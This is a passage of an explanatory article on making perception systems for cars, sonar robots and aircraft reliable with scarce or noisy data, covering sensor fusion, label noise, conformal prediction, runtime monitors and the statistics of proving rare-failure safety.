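When sensors disagree, the standard statistical method is to weight each one by its reliability. Suppose a lidar's distance estimate has a noise variance of 1, and a fogged camera's has an independent variance of 9. A plain average of the two has a variance of 2.5, which is much worse than the lidar alone. Weighting the lidar 90% and the camera 10%, in inverse proportion to their variances, reduces the variance to 0.9. To set these weights, the system has to know how unreliable each sensor is at that moment.

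Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested this on K-Radar, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. They added a camera to a detector that already used lidar and radar. They then trained another part of the network to estimate how reliable each region of the camera image was and suppress the unreliable ones. The table gives the average precision for cars.

| Camera view | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, weighted by reliability |
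|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| Partly blocked | 78.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Fully blocked | 59.0% | 55.6% | 59.0% |

Musk is therefore right that an extra sensor can lower accuracy, although here the harmful sensor was the camera. The weighting also needed its own training signal. When the network had to learn reliability from detection errors alone, overall precision was 76.4%, lower than the 78.6% without weighting. Park and colleagues supplied the signal by labelling whole recordings as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. Only nine of the 58 recordings were fully blocked, so the last row of the table is the least certain.

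Lidar improved detection far more than the camera did in these tests. Adding lidar to a detector that used a camera and radar raised average precision from 41.5% to 66.4% across all weather conditions, and from 40.4% to 49.1% in heavy snow.

A simulated test supports the same conclusion. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, blurred parts of nuScenes camera images with patterns taken from dirty lenses and deleted lidar points at random. With the camera alone, mean average precision fell from 35.6% to 20.9%. With both sensors, it fell from 68.5% to 65.7% when they degraded the camera and to 50.1% when they degraded the lidar. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of damage are not equally severe and real fog removes distant lidar points more than near ones, but it shows that a fused system can still depend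 heavily on one sensor.

Neither study tested darkness separately, where lidar and radar have an advantage because they emit their own signal. Both studies also tested research detectors rather than Tesla's software, so they cannot show how safely a car could drive with cameras alone. They are good evidence that such detectors lose a lot of accuracy without lidar, including in bad weather.

### How denoising can erase the target

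Without a second sensor or another image, engineers often use software to clean up the image they have. An ideal recognizer would gain nothing from this, because processing an image cannot add information about what is in it, a principle called the data processing inequality.

Processing the data can still help a recognizer trained on limited data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove this in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* for a classifier very similar to the averaging one in the worked example. Their processing step discards directions that contain only noise, and they show how to find these directions from unlabelled data. In the worked example, halving the dimensions without losing any signal is like doubling the training set, which helps a lot with 50 examples but hardly at all with 5,000.

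They found the same pattern in noisy photographs. Denoising reduced a classifier's errors at every training set size they tried, with the largest relative gain at intermediate sizes. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw. A version trained without clean images gave similar results, so the extra images may not explain the gain.

These gains depend on keeping the signal, and denoising can easily remove a faint object. A simple denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of a five-by-five block. This cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a fifth, but it cuts the brightness of a one-pixel object to a twenty-fifth. The object's signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of five, while that of an object that fills the block rises by the same factor.

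Learned denoisers can fail because targets are rare. Training usually minimizes the average squared error, so the best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Suppose one patch of seabed in 160 contains an object of brightness *A*, the rest are empty, and the noise has a standard deviation of *A*/2. Even when the measured brightness is exactly *A*, the probability that an object is present is only 4.4%, because empty patches are much more common. The denoiser therefore outputs 4.4% of the object's brightness. With half as much noise, it would output 95%. A person looking at the denoised image would see empty seabed, although software could in principle amplify the faint signal that remains.

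In *A Novel Context-Adaptive Fusion of Shadow and Highlight Regions*, Basha, Kiran and colleagues (2025) tried to protect such details in sonar images with a denoiser that uses a map of the regions that matter most to a classifier. This could help with objects the classifier already notices, but if the classifier overlooks a faint mine, the map would not protect it. They also combined a classifier that used only acoustic shadows with one that used the whole image, which raised accuracy from 92.2% to 96.8%. They did not report accuracy without the denoiser, so its contribution is unknown. A cautious team would give the recognizer both the raw and the denoised image.

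### Repairing wrong labels

Averaging also reduces noise in labels. If three annotators each independently mislabel 20% of images in a two-class task, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the earlier formula, this raises the dataset's value from 36% to 63% of a clean one's.

Repeated labelling is not always the best use of annotators' time, though. Three labels on each of 1,000 images are worth about 630 clean examples, while single labels on 3,000 images are worth 1,080. Repetition makes sense when images are scarcer than labels, as in sonar, or when the labels are for a test set. Extra labels also do not correct mistakes that annotators share.

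In a disagreement audit, two annotators label every image, and a third labels only the 32% on which they disagree. This gives the same 10.4% error with an average of 2.32 labels per image instead of three. The audit cannot detect the 4% of images that both annotators got wrong.

A network can replace the second annotator in finding labels that are probably wrong. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so early in training the wrongly labelled examples often have the highest loss. In co-teaching, two networks train together and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix, a later method, sorts examples into probably clean and probably wrong, then discards the suspect labels but keeps the images. Rare targets also have a high loss, even when labelled correctly, so in a safety-critical system an expert should review suspect examples instead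 of the software relabelling them.

Robust losses limit the influence of any one label. The usual loss is −log *c*, where *c* is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The size of its slope is 1/*c*, so a label given a probability of only 0.01 produces a slope of 100. The loss 1 − *c* has a slope of size 1 everywhere, which limits the effect of wrong labels but makes difficult examples slow to learn. A compromise is (1 − *c*^*q*)/*q*. With *q* = 0.7, the size of the slope at *c* = 0.01 is about 4. Robust losses have the opposite effect to focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples, so a team has to judge whether its difficult examples are mostly rare or mostly mislabelled.

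In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted MSTAR's training labels and compared several of these methods, though not the robust losses. They changed 40% of the labels to random other classes in one test, and in another they swapped 40% between similar classes, such as the T62 and T72 tanks.

| Training method | Random errors | Errors between similar classes |
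|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Co-teaching | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| DivideMix | 94.0% | 76.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, image only | 96.4% | 86.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, image and scattering features | 98.1% | 90.7% |

Co-teaching and DivideMix worked well on random errors but gave no benefit when the errors were between similar classes. With only 20% of labels swapped, DivideMix scored 86.8%, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training. People are more likely to confuse similar vehicles than to label at random, so tests with random errors make these methods look more useful than they are.

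### Known structure in radar echoes

The last row of the table uses physics. At the frequencies these radars use, the echo from a vehicle is close to a sum of echoes from a few dozen points and edges, called scattering centres. For radar frequency *f* and viewing angle φ, a simplified version of the standard model is

echo(*f*, φ) = Σ *A*ᵢ · (j*f*/*f*₀)^αᵢ · exp(−j4π*f*(*x*ᵢ cos φ + *y*ᵢ sin φ)/*c*)

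Here *A*ᵢ is the strength of centre *i*, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is its position, *f*₀ is the radar's central frequency, *c* is now the speed of light, and j is the square root of −1. The exponent αᵢ depends on the shape of the surface and is 1 for a flat one. The full model adds terms for the length and direction of edges, so each centre is described by seven numbers. Fu and colleagues used 40 centres, or 280 numbers, compared with 16,384 for a 128 × 128-pixel image.

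With these numbers, as with good pretrained features, a small training set has less noise to average out. In the extreme case, physics supplies the whole direction **u** and the classifier needs no training. If that direction is wrong by an angle θ, the error is Φ(−*a* cos θ). At *a* = 2, a 30-degree mistake gives an error of 4.2%, which is better than learning from 500 examples (5.1%) but worse than learning from 5,000 (2.5%). A 60-degree mistake gives 16%. So approximate physics, too, can reduce the error for a team with 50 examples and increase it for a team with 5,000.

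Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model*, used 3D models of three MSTAR vehicles to calculate 360 sets of scattering centres for each. These sets contain no background, so a network cannot learn from them to identify a vehicle by the grass around it. The team trained a network on these sets and a few real images, then tested it on 587 other real images.

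| Real images per vehicle | Same image network, no physics | Best of four networks, no physics | With scattering centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| 60 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 96.6% |

At ten images per vehicle, the physics helped about as much as tripling the number of real images. With one or five images per vehicle, an ordinary network did better without the physics. On a second dataset with three types of aircraft and five real images of each, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 63.0%.

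How the team added the physics mattered greatly. Simply training on real and simulated data together lowered accuracy with ten images from 77.8% to 75.6%. The gain came from extra steps that filtered out irrelevant features and matched the simulated classes to the real ones. Zhao and colleagues chose the settings for these steps based on accuracy on this same task, so 85.7% is probably somewhat optimistic.

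Scattering centres extracted from real images are less dependable than calculated ones. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) reports that speckle easily disrupts the usual extraction methods, which also miss real but weak scatterers. Fu and colleagues found that if a vehicle has fewer than 40 centres, the software fills the list with points from the background, and if it has more, some useful ones are lost. When they gave the scattering features to another method for handling wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.8%.

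### Learning hazards from a few dozen failures

Physics can also indicate which parts of an image a network should focus on. In *GAFT* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize objects that could trap a small wheeled robot in a forest. They had 2,817 images of normal driving and 124 hazard images, which came from 40 occasions when the robot got stuck and a person had to free it. The hazards were pale fallen logs and dark, stubby pieces of wood.

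They started with DINOv2, a predecessor of the DINOv3 foundation model, and 15,223 forest images with matching depth measurements. A different robot had recorded the images, which had no hazard labels. For each image, software estimated the ground plane and marked everything between 5 and 50 centimetres above it and less than five metres away, giving nearer objects more weight. They then used low-rank adaptation to shift the model's attention towards the marked areas, while penalising large changes to its original features. Finally, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on the hazard images. In use, the robot needs only an ordinary camera.

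The test was whether a model trained on one kind of hazard could recognize the other. The main score, F2, combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, because a missed hazard is worse than a needless stop.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.042 |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 5.0% | 65.0% | 0.061 |
| DINOv2, best of four fine-tuned on hazard labels alone | 3.5% | 16.7% | 0.028 |
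| GAFT | 35.8% | 74.9% | 0.376 |

The models fine-tuned on hazard labels alone scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on the kind of hazard they had trained on, and almost zero on the other. They had evidently learned the appearance of one kind of obstacle rather than what makes an obstacle dangerous. GAFT did far better but still missed nearly two-thirds of the hazard images. Results also varied widely across ten training runs, and the best run scored 0.570. The team split the normal images at random, so near-duplicates in the training and test sets may have inflated the precision. They have not tested whether a robot using GAFT gets stuck less often.

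GAFT's assumption that danger lies in nearby objects above the ground is sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues note that a robot can often drive through tall grass, while inconspicuous things near the ground can stop it. A hole lies below the ground plane, so the geometric map gives it no weight. The final classifier can learn from the labels that grass is harmless, but it may have trouble learning about holes because it receives little information from areas with low attention weights.

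Physics can also limit what a vehicle does after its network has made a decision. Waymo's separate safety layer checks each planned path against physical limits as well as traffic laws. Such limits can be set without examples of crashes, and they hold in situations that nobody has recorded. A car's minimum braking distance is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 72 km/h this is about 29 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7, but about 200 metres on ice with μ = 0.1. A car that uses the dry-road value on ice will brake far too late, even though the formula is correct.

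## Can a system tell when its training data are not enough?

A car on ice can slow down in time only if it detects that the dry-road friction value no longer applies. A recognizer likewise needs a measure of how well its training data support each answer. That measure should distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove (epistemic) from uncertainty that would remain (aleatoric), because the two require different responses.

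A straight line fitted to *n* points shows both. Suppose the measurements scatter around the true line with variance σ², and the training inputs have mean *m* and variance *v*. The prediction error for a new measurement at *x* then has variance

σ² + σ²(1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)²/(*nv*))

The first σ² is the scatter of the new measurement itself, which no amount of training data removes. The rest comes from errors in the fitted line. It shrinks as *n* grows and increases with distance from the middle of the training inputs. With 100 points, it adds 1% to the variance at the middle but 101% ten standard deviations away. With 10,000 points, it adds about 1% even at that distance. But the formula assumes that the relation stays straight, so it cannot detect a bend beyond the last training point.

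### Calibration and misplaced confidence

A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. The Air Force's prototype targeting system was far from calibrated, since it was 90% confident but right only about 25% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If one seabed patch in 160 contains a target, a program that gave every patch a probability of 1/160 would be perfectly calibrated but would find no targets.

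The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In a two-class problem, a score of 8 means a confidence of 99.97%. Dividing that score by 4 gives 2, which lowers the confidence to 88%. According to the National Academies report, these simple corrections need very little calibration data, and a car can keep adjusting them as it drives because it sees where pedestrians went within seconds of predicting their movements.

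Dividing the scores by one constant cannot fix confidence far from the training data. In the worked example, the correct score for a reading **x** is 2**u**·**x**/*s*². With *a* = 2, this is 8 at the class centre **u** and 80 at 10**u**, which is 18 standard deviations from the centre, where there would be no training examples. Even after division by 4, the score at 10**u** is 20, which implies a chance of error of about one in 500 million. The calculation compares the known classes with each other without testing whether any of them fits the reading. ReLU networks often behave the same way, because their scores change linearly far enough out in any direction.

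### Three ways to represent missing data

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. For a yes-or-no question, if the networks give probabilities *p*ᵢ with average *p̄*, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. If ten networks all predict 50%, all of it is in the first term on the right, and more data may not reduce it. If five predict 0% and the other five predict 100%, all of it is in the second term, and more data might reduce it. But networks trained on the same narrow dataset can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

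Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the network's weights and use the training data to narrow it. Each prediction averages over the weights that are still plausible, so it stays spread out when there are few examples. Exact calculation is impractical for a network with millions of weights. A common approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures the spread of the results.

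A Gaussian process describes the unknown function directly, without using weights. It assumes that the outputs at two inputs have a correlation ρ that falls as the distance between the inputs grows. After one noise-free example, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance remains at a new input. A common choice is ρ = exp(−*D*²/2*L*²), where *D* is the distance and *L* is a chosen length. With this choice, 63% of the variance remains at a distance of *L* and 99.99% at 3*L*. The uncertainty therefore returns to its starting level far from the data, as a safety engineer would want. Doubling the number of examples makes exact calculation take eight times as long. Distance between raw images is also a poor measure of their similarity, so engineers often measure distance between a network's features instead.

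Computing demands also limit ensembles and dropout, which need several networks or several passes per image, as Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. They prefer to train one network to estimate the noise in each of its predictions. They argue that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data grow and so reveals less about which objects are hard to locate. That is reasonable for cars in a large driving dataset, but much less so for a mine that appears twice in the training set.

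### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees that its probabilities are right. Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to any of them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled examples that the network has not trained on, called the calibration set.
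2. Give each one a score that is high when the network did badly, such as one minus the probability it gave to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as a threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new image, output every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration set, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This chance is called coverage, and the lower bound holds however bad the network is. However, a bad network produces large sets, such as "mine, rock or debris", that are of little use.

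A small calibration set limits the coverage an engineer can ask for. At 99% coverage, the threshold is finite only if there are at least 99 examples. With 98, *k* is 99 but there is no 99th score, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every class. A finite threshold takes at least 999 examples at 99.9% coverage, and almost a billion at the error rate that safety engineers quote, one in a billion.

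The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a formula for how much coverage varies between them:

variance of coverage ≈ α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2)

With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With 1,000 examples, the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for most purposes, the standard deviation is about one point. Near-copies increase the variation. If 10,000 video frames are equivalent to only 111 independent ones, the standard deviation is about 3 points, rather than the 0.3 that the formula gives for *n* = 10,000.

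*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft but may have little data for some regions. It proposes a guarantee for the individual predictor being used instead of an average over predictors. A stricter threshold can provide this. With 100 calibration examples, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage for about 98% of calibration sets, but it makes the prediction sets larger. Another option is full conformal prediction, which avoids splitting the data but normally requires refitting the model for every candidate answer. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) develops this method for images because splitting scarce data makes coverage less stable.

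A car also has to locate pedestrians, so Ries and colleagues applied the method to the four edges of the box around each object. To guarantee 90% coverage of the whole box without assumptions about how the four errors are related, each edge needs 97.5% coverage, which takes at least 39 calibration examples. They also divided each error by the network's own noise estimate, which widens the margins for hard objects and narrows them for easy ones. On KITTI, the average overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones rose from 75% to 80%. The share of true boxes that fit entirely inside the enlarged ones fell slightly, from 75% to 72%, but stayed above the 60% that their settings guaranteed.

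### When the guarantee fails

Conformal prediction requires the calibration and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. A change in weather violates this requirement, because a foggy drive is not a random draw from a year of mostly clear drives.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect on a standard object detector using conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of objects missed. With a confidence threshold set on clear days to keep misses to at most 20%, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a smaller set of bad-weather photographs, separate thresholds for each condition worked with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per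 image. However, this approach requires the car to identify the current condition, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a theoretical bound on how much coverage can be lost when the distribution of errors shifts. The loss is at most the largest change in the probability of any event. If that change is 15 percentage points, coverage of 90% can fall to 75% but no lower. However, engineers rarely know the size of the change for conditions that nobody has recorded.

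The mix of classes must also stay the same, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows with resampled test data. Average coverage, like average accuracy, can be high even when a system fails completely on a rare class. Always answering "no target" on Moore and colleagues' sonar patches would give 99.4% coverage.

The direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. Guaranteeing 99% coverage of mines would then take 99 mines in the calibration set, or about 16,000 patches if one patch in 160 contains a mine. This becomes impractical with many rare classes. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) found that existing methods produced either small sets that often omitted the rare classes or very large sets that included them. It proposes compromises between the two. One aims at macro-coverage,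 the unweighted average of the coverage in each class. A system that never reports a mine would score only 50% on this measure.

### A test on planned driving paths

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested separate thresholds in a driving simulator. They drew a car's planned path on its camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features, then used conformal prediction to set thresholds that should flag 90% of unsafe paths. The best version gave more weight to calibration examples from similar scenes. The test set had 15,321 frames from scenarios not used for calibration. The table gives results for one of the two models they tried.

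| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| One threshold for both classes, adapted to the scene | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Separate thresholds, same in every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Separate thresholds, adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% |

With a shared threshold, the monitor fell far short of the 90% target on the rare, dangerous class. With separate thresholds it came close, but it then raised an alarm on more than half of the safe paths. Each row shows only one operating point, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better distinguishing safe from unsafe paths and how much from raising more alarms. The frames came from only 30 scenarios of three kinds, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 15,321.

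About a quarter of the alarms in this test were real, because one path in six was unsafe. If only one path in 100,000 were unsafe, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 58,000 false alarms for every real one, although ordinary driving would probably trigger fewer false alarms than these difficult scenarios did. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of finding rare cases with both high recall and high precision among the main obstacles to safer systems.

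### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data. One method measures the distance from a new image's features to those of the nearest training images and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Other methods look for unusual patterns in the network's internal features. Still others train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, then flag new images that it rebuilds badly.

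Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a useless detector would score about 95% on this measure, because it must flag nearly everything to catch that many. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random abnormal input gets a higher alarm score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

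Novelty detection can miss an input that looks familiar but means something new. Koopman's stop sign looks much the same on a pole as in a construction worker's hand, and a new type of mine might look like a common rock. The National Academies report says novelty detection works only if the network's features for a new object differ from those for known objects, which depends on having enough variety in the training data. If a network has learned to tell two tanks apart by hull length alone, a third tank with the same hull length as one of them will be at zero distance from it. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports the same weakness in a method that slightly alters a network's parameters and measures how much its answer changes. Vehicle types missing from a reference library are also difficult because a network may place them close to types it has seen.

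A detector can also fail on familiar images and work correctly on unfamiliar ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could predict when a detector would miss a person in everyday photographs. Three standard out-of-distribution methods had an AUROC of 52 to 54%, barely better than guessing. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures reached 93%. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a foundation model and treats a mismatch as a sign of possible failure. When it was set to reject 5% of the images the detector had handled correctly, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64% to 85%. In bad weather, the share rose only from 66% to 71%.

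This monitor needed about 58,000 labelled training images. A sonar team with 60 images of mines would have very few failures to learn from, so the approach works best where data are plentiful.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Aircraft landing by camera must locate the runway in each image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors on a neural network that detects runways. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second checked for unusual brightness, saturation or detail in the image, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. The detector was wrong on 20% of 2,212 simulated images of runways it had not seen before.

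| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the detector's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Rejecting a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of errors. The first two monitors hardly beat random rejection on these images, while the internal-feature monitor clearly did. Together, the three monitors discarded 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are still too high for safety-critical use.

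Artificial corruption reversed the ranking. Even with the lightest noise tested, the image-property monitor rejected 99.8% of images and caught every error, although the detector was still right on 68% of the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the internal-feature monitor caught only 6% of those failures. The noise evidently disturbed the features that monitor relied on. Combining monitors therefore makes sense, despite the false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that a run-time monitor should also watch the sensors, the surroundings, data flow and the delay in the model's response.

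### What to do with a warning

The simplest response is abstention, in which the system passes the case on instead of answering. If a wrong answer carries a loss of *C* and a referral carries a loss of *h*, the system should abstain whenever the probability of error exceeds *h*/*C*. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad as a referral, the limit is 0.1%. At that error rate, it takes about 10,000 cases to see ten errors, so a team with little data cannot check the system's confidence well enough to set the limit precisely.

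Taylor and colleagues propose a similar rule for individual detections. If an engineer will accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object, the system should keep every detection whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, it would keep detections that are as little as 1% likely to be real. The rule makes the trade-off between false alarms and misses explicit, but it depends on calibrated probabilities. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee on the miss rate but have not yet done so.

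Human review suits mine hunting, where an analyst can often look at doubtful images after the survey, but even there time can be short. If a robot refers 5,000 patches and each takes 20 seconds, the review takes about 28 hours. A car has no time for such a review, and a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of images at ten images a second would raise 36 false alarms an hour. People start to ignore alarms that are usually false, which Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

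Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes, as *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explains for software that predicts how other road users will move. In the best case, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. If the prediction errors are independent from frame to frame and shift by 1.4 standard deviations when conditions change, then at ten frames a second, allowing one false alarm an hour gives a delay of about one second. Allowing one every thousand hours increases the delay to about 1.7 seconds, and a car at 72 km/h travels 14 metres in the extra 0.7 seconds.

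Slowing down is often the best first response because a false alarm then does little harm. On a dry road, cutting the speed from 72 to 36 km/h shortens the braking distance from 29 metres to 7. It also gives the sensors twice as long to examine what is ahead.

A stronger warning can trigger a switch to a simpler backup, such as a controller that holds the lane and keeps its distance using radar and fixed rules. Engineers can analyse such a controller far more thoroughly than a large network. The switch must happen while the backup can still recover, and the backup should not rely on the sensor that failed, since a second program is no help if it uses the same mud-covered camera.

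The last resort for a road vehicle is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Stopping works on a street with a free kerb but can be dangerous in a live motorway lane, on a railway crossing or in the path of an ambulance. An aircraft close to the runway cannot stop and has to climb away and try the landing again. An underwater robot can often surface, but not safely under ice or in a shipping lane.

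Bad conditions can both trigger a warning and make stopping more dangerous. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 98 metres to stop on a dry road. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, that driver would hit a car that had stopped in the lane because its monitor had flagged the camera data as unreliable. The fog may also trigger the same warning in every car of a fleet within a few minutes. A safer plan is to slow down early with the hazard lights on and leave the road at the next exit, but the system must then keep driving for a while on data it has just flagged as inadequate.

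## How much testing does it take to show that such a system is safe?

Warnings and fallbacks lower the risk, but a developer still has to show that the whole system is safe enough to use. Scarce data make this harder, much as they make learning harder, because a test contains few independent examples of the events that matter for safety.

### Small test sets

Suppose a network correctly classifies 80 of 86 sonar patches, a test set as large as the one in Mine-JEPA's two-class comparison. Its measured accuracy is 93%. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. If the measured accuracy on *n* independent images is *m*, one standard method includes every true accuracy *p* for which

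|*m* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 80 correct out of 86, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 2,500 independent images. The 10,000 seabed frames in the earlier example are equivalent to only about 111 independent images, which would leave a margin of nearly five points.

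The interval also assumes that the team used the test set only once. As with the tuning of the large sonar networks, choosing the best of several test scores makes the result look too good. If a team tries 20 networks that all have a true accuracy of 93% and make independent errors, the best score on 86 images will average about 98%. Networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller. Teams can avoid it by making every choice on a validation set and saving the test set for the end.

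Near-copies of training images in the test set, as in the random radar splits, also inflate scores. If half the test images have near-copies in the training set and the network gets all of those right, a network that is 80% accurate on new images will score 90%. Adding more test images with the same proportion of near-copies would narrow the confidence interval around 90% without correcting the error.

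### The rule of three

Safety targets often concern failures so rare that a test contains none. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure,

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Modest targets are feasible to test. To show that a recognizer misses at most 5% of mines, a navy would need it to find about 60 different mines without a miss. He and colleagues give a target of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and showing that a robot meets it would take 30,000 items without a failure.

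The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. One failure during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two would raise it to 6.3.

A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure, compared with 74% for one that is ten times better.

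### An old problem in software

Aerospace engineers described this limit long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

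They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the same limit for software that must be extremely dependable. It also notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, even though the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

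Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs, does not remove the difficulty for an observer with little prior knowledge. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after *t*₀ failure-free hours, the probability of another *t* hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A billion failure-free hours would therefore give only an even chance of a billion more.

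### 275 million miles

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

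This is the easiest version of the question. The table shows the miles needed for harder ones, and for more common events.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
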